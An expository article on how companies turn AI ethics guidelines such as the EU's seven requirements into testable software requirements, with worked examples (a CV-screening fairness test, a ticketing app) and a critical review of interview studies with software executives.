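# How AI ethics guidelines become ethical requirements in the management of software companies

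## Ethics guidelines, requirements and the levels of management

AI ethics guidelines are documents in which governments, companies, professional associations and campaign groups set out how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Most list principles such as fairness, transparency and privacy, with a paragraph or two on each, and few have any legal force. When a software company adopts one of these documents, its managers and engineers have to work out how the guidelines apply to a particular product. The industry usually calls this work responsible AI. Its basic unit is the ethical requirement, a stated condition, derived from a guideline or principle, that an AI system or its makers must meet.

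### How the guidelines multiplied

Most of the guidelines date from the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 of them, 88% released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, reviewed 200 documents in six languages. Of these, 129 came out between 2017 and 2019, including 61 in 2018, and 58 came from the United States. In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation with ten principles, which *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) describes as the first global guideline on AI ethics.

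The same words recur across the documents. Jobin and her co-authors sorted what they read into eleven principles, none of which appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The remaining six were beneficence, freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity.

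AI ethics guidelines often use the same terms with different meanings, so two companies could adopt the same principle and build quite different products. On transparency, some issuers wanted developers to disclose their source code, while others wanted them to disclose the system's limits, the data it used, or merely the fact that AI was in use. Corrêa and colleagues compared two definitions of transparency and found that only one included auditing, which can mean a review by an outside party. They found a similar difference over "human-centredness". The goal in one document was technology that benefits people at large, while in another, IBM asked designers to respect the values of "your user group in mind", which could be a small group.

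The guidelines also give little help with method. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) reports that Franzke examined 70 of them in 2022 and concluded that they largely ignore how to apply ethical principles to the use of technology. It is also not always clear who should apply them. When Jobin and colleagues classified the documents by audience, 27 addressed several groups at once, 24 addressed the issuer's own members or employees, and 13 specified no audience. Three addressed developers or designers, and there was no category for managers.

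### The EU guidelines

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), or the EU guidelines, are the most important guidelines for research on software managers. An independent expert group appointed by the Commission presented them on 8 April 2019, after a draft from December 2018 had drawn more than 500 comments. The group held that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. It left lawfulness largely to existing law and concentrated on ethics and robustness.

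The group based the ethical part on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (people can find out what a system does and why). It then translated these into seven more concrete "key requirements".

| Requirement | What it asks | Principle behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and keep proper oversight of the system | Respect for human autonomy |
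| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong | Prevention of harm |
| Privacy and data governance | The organisation protects personal data and looks after the quality of data and access to it | Prevention of harm |
| Transparency | People know that they are dealing with an AI system and get explanations suited to them; its makers can trace its decisions | Explicability |
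| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities; its makers involve those it affects | Fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits people, including future generations, and is environmentally sustainable | Fairness and prevention of harm |
| Accountability | Someone answers for the system and its outcomes, auditors can assess it, and people can obtain redress | Fairness |

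The expert group derived the requirements from the principles only loosely. It stated which principle each requirement is close to but gave no argument leading from one to the other. It linked three requirements to fairness and one to explicability. Others have matched them differently. In *Implementing AI Ethics*, an interview study of Finnish software executives, Agbese, Khan, Mohanani and colleagues (2023) matched the seven requirements to the eleven principles from the 2019 review. They placed accountability under responsibility, whereas the expert group had linked it to fairness.

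The group supplied a checklist for putting the requirements into practice, which developers and organisations that use AI fill in themselves. It published a draft alongside the guidelines, and organisations could test the draft between June and December 2019. The group issued the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020.

### What engineers mean by a requirement

In software engineering, "requirement" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. It means a statement of what a system must do, or how well it must do it, that is precise enough for someone to check the result.

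For a bus ticketing app, "When a passenger pays, the app displays a ticket code" is a functional requirement because it describes something the system does. "The code appears within two seconds in 99 of 100 purchases" is a non-functional requirement because it describes a quality of the system, in this case speed. Other non-functional requirements commonly cover reliability, security and ease of use. A tester can check both ticket-code requirements by buying tickets and, for the second, timing how long the code takes to appear. In a well-run project, each requirement also has an owner, often a product manager, who settles developers' doubts about what it means, approves any changes, and is accountable if the product ships without it.

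The seven EU requirements do not meet this test as written. Under transparency, the expert group asked that developers explain AI systems and their decisions "in a manner adapted to the stakeholder concerned". A developer who received that sentence as a work order would still need to know which decisions and stakeholders it covers, how to judge whether an explanation has succeeded, and who in the company may approve it.

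Some of the seven requirements are closer to being testable than others. The demand that people know when they are interacting with an AI system needs only a little more detail before a tester could check it in the app. No tester could write a check for the demand that AI systems benefit all human beings, including future generations. Such vagueness is understandable, because the expert group was writing for hospitals, banks and game studios alike, and a threshold that suited one of them would have been useless to the others. In recital 27 of the later EU AI Act, the legislators call the same seven items "non-binding ethical principles", which describes them better than the expert group's word, "requirements".

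A second mismatch is that an engineering requirement normally describes the system, whereas several of the EU requirements concern the organisation around it. Redress is an example. Developers can build a form on which a customer contests an automated decision, but they cannot pay someone to read the forms or give that person the authority to overturn the decision.

A company that adopts the EU guidelines therefore still has most of the work to do. It has to decide which of the seven requirements apply to its products, restate those in a form that can be checked (the engineering association IEEE published a standard process for this, IEEE 7000, in 2021), and assign each to someone with the means to carry it out. Who that is depends on how the company divides up its decisions.

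### Who decides what in a software company

Senior management consists of the board and the executives. They set the strategy, including which markets the company will enter and which risks it will accept, and divide the budget. Middle management turns that strategy into funded projects. It includes product managers, who decide what a product should do next; portfolio managers, who compare products and projects; and programme managers, who coordinate projects that depend on each other. The teams are the developers, designers, testers and project leads who build the system. They decide how to build it and settle many small questions that nobody above them has considered. In a small firm, one person may work at two or all three of these levels.

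In the redress example, each level makes different decisions. Senior managers decide whether the company will let customers contest automated decisions and how much that may cost. Middle managers decide whether the project starts this quarter or waits behind other work. The team decides where the form goes and what the system records about each automated decision. If the system records too little, the person reading the complaints will have nothing to review.

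Much of the middle level's power lies in portfolio management, which means deciding which products and projects a company funds, continues or stops. A company with ten proposals and enough developers for six has to refuse or postpone four, even if all ten are good. Agbese and colleagues describe portfolio management as covering existing and new products, development strategy, partnerships and contracts. They call it one of the essential areas of a business that link strategy to product development. Ethical requirements compete with other proposals at this point, because testing a system for bias may need the same developers as adding a payment method.

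Many software companies run this process using agile methods. An agile team works in short cycles, commonly about two weeks long, then shows the result and revises the plan based on what it has learned. In agile portfolio management, managers also revisit their choices frequently as customers and markets change. Critics of this approach object that the pace can fragment a company's results and obscure how each piece of work serves the company's goals.

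### Themes, epics, features and stories

Agile companies connect the levels of management by describing work in four sizes. A theme is a strategic aim. An epic is a body of work that serves the theme and is too big for one team to finish in a single cycle. A feature is a distinct thing the product will offer its users. A story is a task small enough for one team to complete within a cycle, usually written from the user's point of view. In the framework that Agbese and colleagues adopted, themes belong to top management, epics to middle management, and features and stories to the operational level, with stories going to individual teams.

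For the company with the bus-ticketing app, the four might look like this:

| Size | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | Senior management | Win over commuters, most of whom still buy paper passes |
| Epic | Middle management | Sell monthly passes in the app |
| Feature | Product staff and team leads at the operational level | Automatic renewal of a monthly pass |
| Story | One team | "As a commuter, I want my pass to renew on the first of the month so that I can board without queuing" |

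The story is not finished until it passes its own check. A tester sets up an account whose pass runs out on 31 March, moves the clock forward a day, and confirms that the pass is valid on 1 April and that the app has charged the card once.

A developer can see why she is working on renewals by tracing the story up to the commuters whom the executives want to win over, and an executive can check progress on the commuter plan by tracing the theme down and counting the finished stories. Some companies do without themes or use "epic" for something much smaller, but breaking a large aim into traceable pieces is widespread. The sentence form of a user story can also express an ethical goal, in which case it is an ethical user story.

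Work that doesn't belong to a theme is at a disadvantage. A tester who cares whether the app serves blind passengers may write an excellent story about it, but unless someone higher up has included that aim in a theme, the team has to weigh the story against others that executives have specifically requested.

### Where a guideline becomes binding

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decision-making, keeps a public collection of AI ethics guidelines called the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*. The inventory counts a policy as binding if the organisation that issued it can sanction those who ignore it. A company's own guidelines can meet this definition, for example if the company sets up an ethics board to enforce them. Haas and Gießler's *In the realm of paper tigers* (2020) found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of the more than 160 guidelines in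 the inventory in April 2020. They wrote that even the IEEE's guidelines had largely failed to take effect because large technology companies did not implement them, although many of those companies' engineers were IEEE members.

The same definition applies at each level of a company. An executive can publish a list of principles without attaching any consequence to ignoring them. A portfolio manager can withhold money from a project until its leaders show how they will meet a given requirement, and a team can refuse to call a story finished until it passes its check. Each can compel someone, though over different things, and the team's refusal has little effect if a manager can order the release anyway. The question is therefore at which level, if any, a guideline becomes binding.

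## How a principle is rewritten as a requirement

A company could give its developers the principles without rewriting them. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested something close to this with the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional association. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read only that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. All participants then responded to 11 dilemmas, seven of them based on questions developers had posted online, by choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

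Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference on any of the dilemmas, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner whenever it detected a test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not. None of the 19 students who recognised the scandal said they would write it. Stories about real consequences may therefore work better than a code of ethics, although those students may have differed from their classmates in other ways.

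The experiment measured what people said they would do, and with 168 participants it could have missed a small effect. But its result fits a meta-analysis that Mittelstadt (2019) cites in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, which found that simply having a code did not measurably reduce misconduct at work. Codes had an effect only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. A requirement at least gives a company something specific to enforce. McNamara and colleagues did not compare requirements with codes, so their experiment does not show how much better a requirement would work.

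### Deriving requirements from principles

The most direct method comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system must do. In *Ethical Requirements for AI Systems*, Guizzardi, Amaral and colleagues (2020) start from a set of ethical principles, or from the code of conduct of an existing occupation such as bus drivers or doctors, and turn it into entries in a system's specification. An entry can be a function, a standard for how well or how safely the system performs a function, or an assumption about the surroundings where it will operate.

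Rewriting a principle as a requirement takes three steps, illustrated here with a driverless car. The engineers first list every type of person the system affects. Requirements engineers often list only the users, but this list also includes pedestrians, cyclists and the drivers of nearby cars. For each type of person and each principle, they then write down what that person needs from the car. Finally, they turn each need into entries that a developer can build.

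| Principle | What the people affected need | What goes into the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | The car does not drive too close to cyclists | A function that recognises cyclists, and a limit that keeps the car 0.75 metres away from them |
| Autonomy (here, privacy) | The car does not send out personal information about pedestrians | No function that sends personal information |
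| Beneficence | The car lets another car cut in | Functions that recognise a car trying to cut in and make room for it |
| Explicability | The car can tell passengers which route it is taking and why | A function that generates explanations, for example that traffic on the other route is slow |

A tester can check the cyclist entry with a measuring tape, unlike the principle of "non-maleficence". But the figure of 0.75 metres does not follow from the principle, and German traffic law requires drivers to leave cyclists 1.5 metres in town. Someone has to weigh the cyclist's safety against the car's progress through a narrow street, and that judgement is easy to overlook when the specification contains only a number.

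The same group extended the method in *An ontology-based approach to engineering ethicality requirements* (2023). Engineers now analyze the concept behind a principle before asking what people need, so that they agree on what they are looking for. Earlier work had done this for beneficence and non-maleficence. The 2023 paper added explicability and autonomy, and checked how much of the EU guidelines the method covers. Justice, the principle closest to fairness, is the only one of the five in the table's original list that this work leaves out.

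*Ethical Requirements in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that companies have not widely applied requirements engineering to AI systems, and that data scientists now often specify the high-level requirements. As a result, data quality can take priority over the needs of the people these systems affect.

### Cards and ethical user stories

The derivation depends on somebody first thinking of the needs. Finnish researchers designed the ECCOLA card deck to help with this. Its 22 cards cover nine themes, such as transparency, fairness and accountability, and each card has questions for the people making the system to discuss. One card deals with privacy and data, another with human oversight, and another with how the team documents its trade-offs. Besides developers, executives in marine transport have used the cards.

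A discussion usually produces a concern, which the team can write down as an ethical user story in the form "As a [role], I want [goal] so that [reason]". *The Ethical Requirements Stack* (Agbese, Rousi and Abrahamsson, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants her data anonymised to protect her privacy.

They tried the whole sequence in two workshops of about three hours each. Ten researchers played managers, developers and other interested parties at a company making a fitness-tracking app. They used seven ECCOLA cards to identify concerns, wrote ethical user stories about them, translated the stories into system requirements, and refined the wording. One story, about a user who wanted her fitness data to remain private, became a requirement that the system let users delete their fitness data at any time.

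A tester can check the deletion requirement, but it covers much less than the story. An app could sell a user's data to an insurer and still delete it when the user asked the next day. To keep the data private, the team would need further requirements on who can see it, where it goes and how long the company keeps it. Someone therefore has to compare the finished requirements with the original story and check for anything missing.

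Agbese and colleagues find the cards good for raising awareness but weak at connecting a value to particular development tasks over many cycles. Ethical user stories capture specific needs but have no structure that relates one story to another. The researchers address this by arranging the requirements in layers, from a broad theme down to single stories. The workshops also included no practising managers, and nobody had to give up a product feature to make room for an ethical one.

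### A template for explanations

Many companies already have guidelines of their own, and these can supply some of the missing detail. *Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems* (Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues, 2022) examines the published AI guidelines of 16 organisations, most of them Finnish. Nine provided software or professional services, five sold to consumers and two were public bodies. Fourteen of the 16 had guidelines on transparency, and 13 of those also covered explainability, always as part of transparency.

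The researchers went through the transparency guidelines word by word and sorted the content under four questions: to whom should the system be explained, what should be explained, in what situation, and who or what should give the explanation? The organisations covered the first two questions in detail. They named customers, users, employees, partners and developers as people who need explanations, and wanted to explain a system's purpose, data, outputs and limits. Only two organisations addressed who or what should give the explanation. One suggested AI that explains itself, and the other suggested special tools.

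Balasubramaniam and colleagues turned the four questions into a fill-in-the-blank sentence modelled on the user story. In one completed version, a developer testing the system wants an explainability tool to explain the system's algorithms. In another, a user wants the system itself to give an "understandable" explanation of its behaviour during use. Separating the two is useful because an explanation that helps a developer may not help a user.

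A tester still can't check the user's version, because the template has no blank for how good the explanation must be. A bank might add that eight out of ten customers in a trial must correctly name the main reason for a refused loan. The bank would then have to decide whether eight is enough. The study covers only what organisations had published, which may differ from what their developers do.

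Explanations are also only one part of what transparency can mean. According to the University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values*, which draws on long fieldwork in a Finnish AI ethics start-up, transparency once meant that companies opened their records and bookkeeping to outside watchdogs, but in AI it has come to mean showing how a model reaches its decisions. Little of the older meaning survived in the 16 sets of guidelines. Two organisations mentioned scrutiny or the effects of AI on society as reasons for transparency, and one mentioned audits. A team that filled in the template from the other guidelines could do its job fully without letting outsiders examine the company.

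### The IEEE 7000 process

IEEE 7000, a 2021 engineering standard, starts earlier than the other methods, before anyone has settled the system's details. The team first writes a concept of operations, which describes how the system will work in use, who will use it and whom else it will affect. The team then asks those people, or their representatives, what they value and how the system could help or harm it. The questions draw on several schools of moral philosophy and cover benefits and harms, the system's effect on people's character, and the duties its use involves.

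The team tends to end up with more values than any project can serve, so it groups them and ranks the groups. For the most important values, it writes ethical value requirements, which state what the system or the organisation must do to respect each value. Engineers turn these into ordinary system requirements and then check the design for risks to the values. A register records which value each requirement in the specification came from.

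Suppose the company with the bus-ticketing app followed the process. In interviews, passengers on low incomes might mention dignity, because they dislike showing a discount pass in front of other people. An ethical value requirement could be that the app does not reveal a discount to bystanders. The system requirement would be that discount and full-price passes look the same on the screen, and that only the inspector's scanner can tell them apart. A team that started with "fairness" from a list of principles might never have thought of this requirement.

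Under the standard, executives also have to provide people and time for the work, help set priorities among values, and commit the company to the result. Without that commitment, the product manager would have to defend the passengers' dignity alone as the deadline approached.

Agbese and colleagues describe the process as comprehensive but think it fits agile development poorly because its phases run in sequence. They also find few practical methods for using it in agile teams.

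### A constructed example: fairness in CV screening

A hypothetical company sells a tool that reads CVs and shortlists applicants for interview, and the company lists fairness among its published principles. The product manager wants a requirement that a tester can check. She lists the people affected, who include applicants as well as the recruiters who pay for the tool, and concludes that the tool should not disadvantage women or men. She then writes the rule that the lower of the two groups' shortlisting rates must be at least 0.8 times the higher. US federal guidelines on hiring have used the same threshold since 1978, generally treating a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact.

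A tester runs the tool on the applications from one quarter.

| | Applicants | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Women | 150 | 33 | 22% |

Dividing 22 by 30 gives 0.73, which is below 0.8, so the tool fails. Anyone with the same data and the same rule would get the same answer. But the rule itself contains several choices that people cannot make by arithmetic.

The product manager chose to compare women with men. She could have compared age groups, people with and without a disability, or women over 50 with everyone else. A tool can pass both a test comparing women with men and a test comparing older applicants with younger ones, yet still reject nearly all older women.

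She also chose to measure the share of all applicants whom the tool shortlists. Suppose that experienced recruiters read the same CVs and judged 100 of the men and 55 of the women to be qualified, including everyone on the shortlist. The tool would then have shortlisted 60 of the 100 qualified men and 33 of the 55 qualified women, or 60% of each group. If she measured the share of qualified applicants instead, the ratio would be 1 and the tool would pass. Which measure is fairer depends partly on whether one trusts the recruiters. If they undervalue careers with a break for raising children, the second measure will hide the bias that the company wants to find.

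The threshold is also a choice. The tool would have passed at 0.7. To pass at 0.8, it would have had to shortlist three more women (36) or five fewer men (55). Either change would satisfy the rule, although shortlisting fewer men helps no woman. The numbers are also small enough that the difference could be due to chance. Even if the tool treated men and women alike, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in eleven. The company therefore has to decide how many applications it needs before it acts on a result, and whether missing a biased tool is worse than withdrawing a sound one.

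Mittelstadt explains that broad agreement on a principle does not carry over to the rules derived from it, so each stage of the derivation needs its own justification. Even if everyone in the company favours fairness, that is no reason to choose 0.8 over 0.9. A data scientist could settle all of these choices in an afternoon by accepting a software package's default settings, but that would be a mistake because it would leave them unjustified. Whoever makes the choices should be able to answer for them to customers, applicants and courts, and to cover the costs if the tool fails. In most companies that is a senior product manager or an executive, with advice from lawyers and from people who know how applicants fare.

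The finished requirement would specify the groups, the measure, the threshold and the minimum number of applications. It would also assign an owner and set out what happens if the tool fails the test, for instance that recruiters read every CV themselves until it passes again.

The requirement would also need a review date. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a paper on software that changes its own behaviour while running, argues that no single ethical setting is likely to stay appropriate for a system's whole life, because people disagree about what they want from it and their expectations change. The paper uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the limits that law and safety impose, and soft ethics, the choices that remain within those limits. For the CV tool, the legal ban on sex discrimination is a fixed limit, but the company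 can revisit any stricter threshold it has set for itself as it learns more.

### The comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt raises a more basic doubt about starting from principles. AI guidelines had settled on principles much like the four of medical ethics, but he argues that AI development lacks the conditions that make such principles usable in medicine. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas employees of a software company have their main duty to its shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history in which failures led to new rules, such as the Nuremberg Code after the Nazi experiments on human beings. It has ethics committees and professional boards that work out how a principle applies to hard cases, and sanctions that include taking away a doctor's licence to practise. A developer expelled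 from the ACM can continue to work.

In the CV example, the product manager breaks no professional rule if she picks whichever measure lets the tool pass. The rejected applicants are not her clients, and most of them will never learn that she chose between measures.

Part of the comparison with medicine, however, supports rewriting principles as requirements. Mittelstadt observes that doctors seldom reason from high-level principles when they treat patients. They follow their institution's policies, which already take the principles into account, and look to earlier cases. A nurse who asks for a signature before an operation follows the hospital's consent procedure and need not think about autonomy. A hospital that writes such a procedure does much the same work as a company that writes an ethical requirement, although regulators and courts oversee the hospital.

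Others have proposed ways to supply some of that supervision. In *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) propose an independent ethics board, drawn from several interested groups, to interpret the principles and extract requirements for each stage of an AI system's life. They wrote for defence, where a ministry can insist on such a board, whereas a software company would have to set one up against its own short-term interests. In *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) largely accept Mittelstadt's diagnosis and conclude that the industry and its professionals need regulation and that developers' training needs to change.

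His complaint about unproven methods is still more valid than the number of new methods might suggest. The driverless car is an illustration, and the fitness-app workshops took place among researchers, so neither shows that a company released a fairer or safer product because it used the method. *Challenges of responsible AI in practice*, a literature review, gives five reasons why guidelines fail to affect practice: they are abstract, their values conflict, success is hard to measure, different people build different parts of a system, and nobody inside the company advocates for the guidelines or is accountable for them. Careful rewriting can help with abstraction and measurement. The other three problems depend mostly on who has power in the company and how it organises its work.

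### Whether there is a gap to bridge

All these methods assume that a company has a gap to bridge between its principles and its practice. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, describe this in the usual way, as a "principles-to-practices gap". They offer five explanations for it and propose impact assessments to close it. More recent writers think that the image of a gap is wrong.

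Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, point out that the metaphor of bridging a gap between principles and practices implies two separate sides, a straight path between them and ground that stays still. They found none of these in their fieldwork at three start-ups that were working on both their principles and their practices. The start-ups revised their principles as they worked, moved back and forth between the two, and changed their values as circumstances changed. Three small firms cannot represent the industry, and a large company with a published code and thousands of developers may better fit the metaphor that Ruster and Davis reject. *Now You See Me* (2026), on AI in healthcare, nevertheless cites them to support the view that governance is more than translating principles into technical controls.

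In *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, Herzog and Blank object to the motives behind some attempts to put ethical principles into practice. They argue that when companies ask for clear ethical rules, or for experts to supply them, in order to speed up adoption or win trust, the effort can be reduced to rearranging the technical work.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026), a University of Bath study based on interviews with 14 people who design, study or oversee AI systems against human trafficking. Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose a field in which almost everyone is committed to an ethical purpose, so that indifference could not explain why some concerns led to no change. They followed concerns through four moments, at any of which a concern can disappear. Somebody has to notice the concern, judge that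 it matters, be in a position to act on it, and get the result built into the system or the routines around it.

The interviewees meant different things by the same words. One worked on a chatbot for people who might be suffering exploitation, and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. To protect privacy, the chatbot has no accounts, does not collect internet addresses, and has a button for leaving the chat quickly. Another, an investigator, took privacy to mean guarding the data already collected, and wanted to combine as much of it as possible to find victims. Both could agree to a guideline that AI should respect privacy but would write nearly opposite requirements from it.

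Other concerns stalled at a later stage. One researcher knew that a tool for detecting forced labour needed long contact with the people it would affect, but had no money or mandate for it. A technology developer believed that ethics was the responsibility of whoever applies a technology, since its creator cannot know how it will be used. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster lists this habit of dividing a system into modules, as if along a supply chain, as one of four common barriers to responsible AI. The others are a belief in neutrality, a lack of power to act, and organisational culture.

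The Bath study relies on what people said in interviews and includes no trafficking survivors. Its participants worked for police, charities, research bodies and businesses, so it offers little direct evidence about managers in ordinary software companies. But it weakens the idea that a principle is fully defined before anyone turns it into a requirement, because the chatbot's makers arrived at their quick-exit button by imagining a particular user in danger rather than by working from the definition of privacy.

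Even so, they ended up with a set of requirements. A tester can confirm that the chatbot has no accounts, and a manager can refuse a release that adds them. Another team in the study decided against collecting workers' photographs, although frontline staff supported the idea, because the risk of harm was too great. That decision also needs to be written down if later staff are to follow it. The critics' case is therefore strongest against treating requirements as a one-way translation that a team completes at the start, but teams still need to write requirements down.

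It also exposes a weakness in the first step of the methods, where somebody lists the people affected and their needs. When Do-Ngoc and Carmel asked one investigator whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, the investigator had nothing to add. If nobody making the list recognises a concern, it will be left out, however good the template is. For the CV tool, this is a reason to talk to rejected applicants before the product manager decides which groups to compare.

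## What software executives understand by ethical requirements

A product manager can turn fairness into a testable rule, but an executive has to fund the test and accept the result, so it matters what executives think an ethical requirement is. Few researchers have asked them. The most direct evidence comes from Agbese and colleagues, who interviewed ten middle and senior managers at ten Finnish software companies.

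### How the researchers ran the interviews

Executives are hard to reach, so the researchers used snowballing. Two of them approached people they knew in the industry, who then introduced them to others. They contacted 13 people, three of whom could not take part. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and nine were held over Zoom and one in person. The questions were open-ended and drew on two published frameworks for managing a portfolio of products.

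The interviewees were two chief executives, one other executive, a director of product management, three people listed only as "management", and three consultants. Their fields included consumer electronics, video surveillance and telecommunications. Some managed AI products directly and others only indirectly.

Agbese labelled passages in the transcripts by topic and grouped the labels into themes, and a second researcher reviewed the themes. They settled on five, one for each research question: what managers understand by ethical requirements, what value they see in them, what could raise that value, how they implement the requirements now, and how they could do so in practice. The researchers used the seven requirements in the EU guidelines as their reference.

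### The five findings

The managers had a fragmented understanding of ethical requirements. The chief executive of an IT services company said, "I do not claim to have extensive knowledge specific to AI", and relied on the company's existing moral principles. A consumer electronics executive thought of familiar engineering qualities such as reliability. A telecommunications manager called AI ethics one of the "ilities", engineers' slang for non-functional requirements. Another chief executive cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Others spoke of business risks or existing governance structures.

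Each of these answers describes a real part of the work. But a product manager whose boss equates ethics with reliability will receive different instructions from one whose boss equates it with data protection.

The second finding is that these managers saw technical and regulatory value in ethical requirements but no financial value. Agbese and colleagues call a requirement's worth to the company "ethical requirement value", which is easy to confuse with the "ethical value requirement" in IEEE 7000. One consultant said that if customers did not demand ethical consideration, they would not pay for it, "and then I am not ready to build it".

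According to the third finding, ethical requirements could gain value if companies treated them as a way to reduce risk, or sold them as they sell sustainability. The interviewees named profitability, market demand and risk as influences on their decisions. The electronics executive said companies think about green values because customers demand it, helped by "a little bit of legislation". The same executive noticed that ethical requirements were not under finance or in the product road map, which mattered most in decisions, and added that "maybe they should be".

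Fourth, the companies implemented ethical requirements as legal requirements, chiefly those of the GDPR. One manager described the GDPR as "almost like an everyday thing" because the company built software for large enterprises. The manager in video surveillance said big companies have to follow it because "it is the law". The electronics executive disliked this approach, distrusting government intervention and believing that customers have the ultimate power.

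Finally, Agbese and colleagues conclude that risk and sustainability are the most feasible ways for managers to go beyond obeying the law, because companies already have tools for both. The telecommunications manager wanted to attach ethics to checklists and to the frameworks that companies use for business risk, compliance and market risk. The electronics executive compared companies that are careful with AI to green energy companies competing against coal. The researchers used the suggestion about risk to develop the ethical requirements stack, a scheme for passing ethical requirements down from executives to teams.

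### Which of the seven EU requirements came up

None of the quoted interviewees mentioned the EU guidelines. The researchers later matched the answers to the guidelines' seven requirements, and some answers fit better than others.

| EU requirement | Nearest answer from an interviewee | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data governance | The company follows the GDPR every day | Close |
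| Technical robustness and safety | Systems should be reliable; decision-makers should consider ethical risks | Close for reliability, looser for business risk |
| Transparency | Engineers should document and explain what a system does | Close, but the researchers counted it as a technical requirement |
| Societal and environmental well-being | A company could market ethical AI in the way others market green values | An analogy |
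| Accountability | The company follows its general moral principles | The researchers' interpretation |
| Human agency and oversight | None | None |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | None | None |

The row on well-being matters most for the researchers' proposals, because they present sustainability as one of the two workable routes. The electronics executive used green energy as an example of how to sell ethics, which is different from saying that the company's AI should use less electricity or serve society better. A company could follow the advice by advertising its fairness tests, without changing its energy use.

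The researchers gave transparency too little credit. Ordinary engineering had led the electronics executive to list "how well we can document and explain the functionality of a system", which covers traceability and explanation, two things the EU guidelines ask for under transparency.

Fairness is the most striking omission from the executives' answers, because most published guidelines include it and biased AI systems had been in the news for years. But interviewees tend to answer an open question with whatever they deal with most often, so a manager who did not mention fairness may well support it. Some executives may also have left out human oversight because they don't think of it as ethics. The GDPR gives people a limited right to have a human review important decisions that a computer has made alone, so a company that follows the law closely may already provide some oversight.

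### How far ten interviews can be trusted

Agbese and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of ten people from one country is small and local. The location probably affected the fourth finding in particular, since American executives might have talked less about data protection law. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. They found that Europeans often knew about responsible AI through the GDPR, whereas many people in the United States and Britain first learned of it through company policies and public debate.

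The sample also contains fewer executives than the study's framing suggests. Three of the ten interviewees were consultants, including the one who stated most clearly that ethics does not pay. A consultant may know several companies well but does not usually set their budgets. Another interviewee belonged to the researchers' own group and was interviewed to test the questions; the researchers kept that interview in the data because they barely changed the questions afterwards. The study never quotes the only person with product management in the job title, so it gives little evidence of how middle managers, who choose which projects go ahead, differ from those at the top.

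It is also hard to tell from the quotations how many interviewees held each view. The paper attributes nearly the same sentence about ethical risks to interviewee 9 in one place and interviewee 4 in another, and does something similar with a remark about the GDPR, probably because of editing errors.

The questions may have encouraged financial answers too. An interviewee who has just discussed a portfolio of products is likely to think of ethics in terms of sales. This does not make the answers false, since managers do have to think about sales when they divide a budget. But they might have answered differently if the interview had begun with a discussion of a customer whom an AI system had harmed.

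The paper appeared in June 2023 and gives no dates for the interviews, but they must have taken place before generative AI reached most companies' products and before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Executives who had never had to decide whether a chatbot could answer customers had less reason to think about misleading answers or human oversight.

Three of the five findings, those on understanding, present value and present implementation, describe what the interviewees said about their companies. The other two, on raising the value of ethical requirements and on risk and sustainability as ways to implement them, are proposals. No quoted executive reported that a company had won customers by marketing ethical AI or reduced its losses by adding ethics to its risk management. The proposals are sensible guesses by people who know how companies work, but they still need testing.

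### Managers in other European countries

Agbese and colleagues cite a supporting 2021 study by Baker-Brunnbauer, who also concluded that managers relied more on general business ethics than on AI ethics principles. He interviewed nine executives, most of them at AI companies. He had planned to recruit only in Austria and Germany but added Scandinavia because people were reluctant to talk openly about ethics. This reluctance suggests that those who agreed to be interviewed were unusually interested in the subject.

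Seven of the nine executives gave AI ethics and morals a high priority, yet most of their companies had no explicit guidelines on AI ethics. Some managers thought they needed none because their products harmed nobody. Others had a document on company values that did not cover AI. Most did not know about the European Commission's work on guidelines, although the EU guidelines had been public since 2019. When the executives ranked six principles, responsibility came first and data privacy second.

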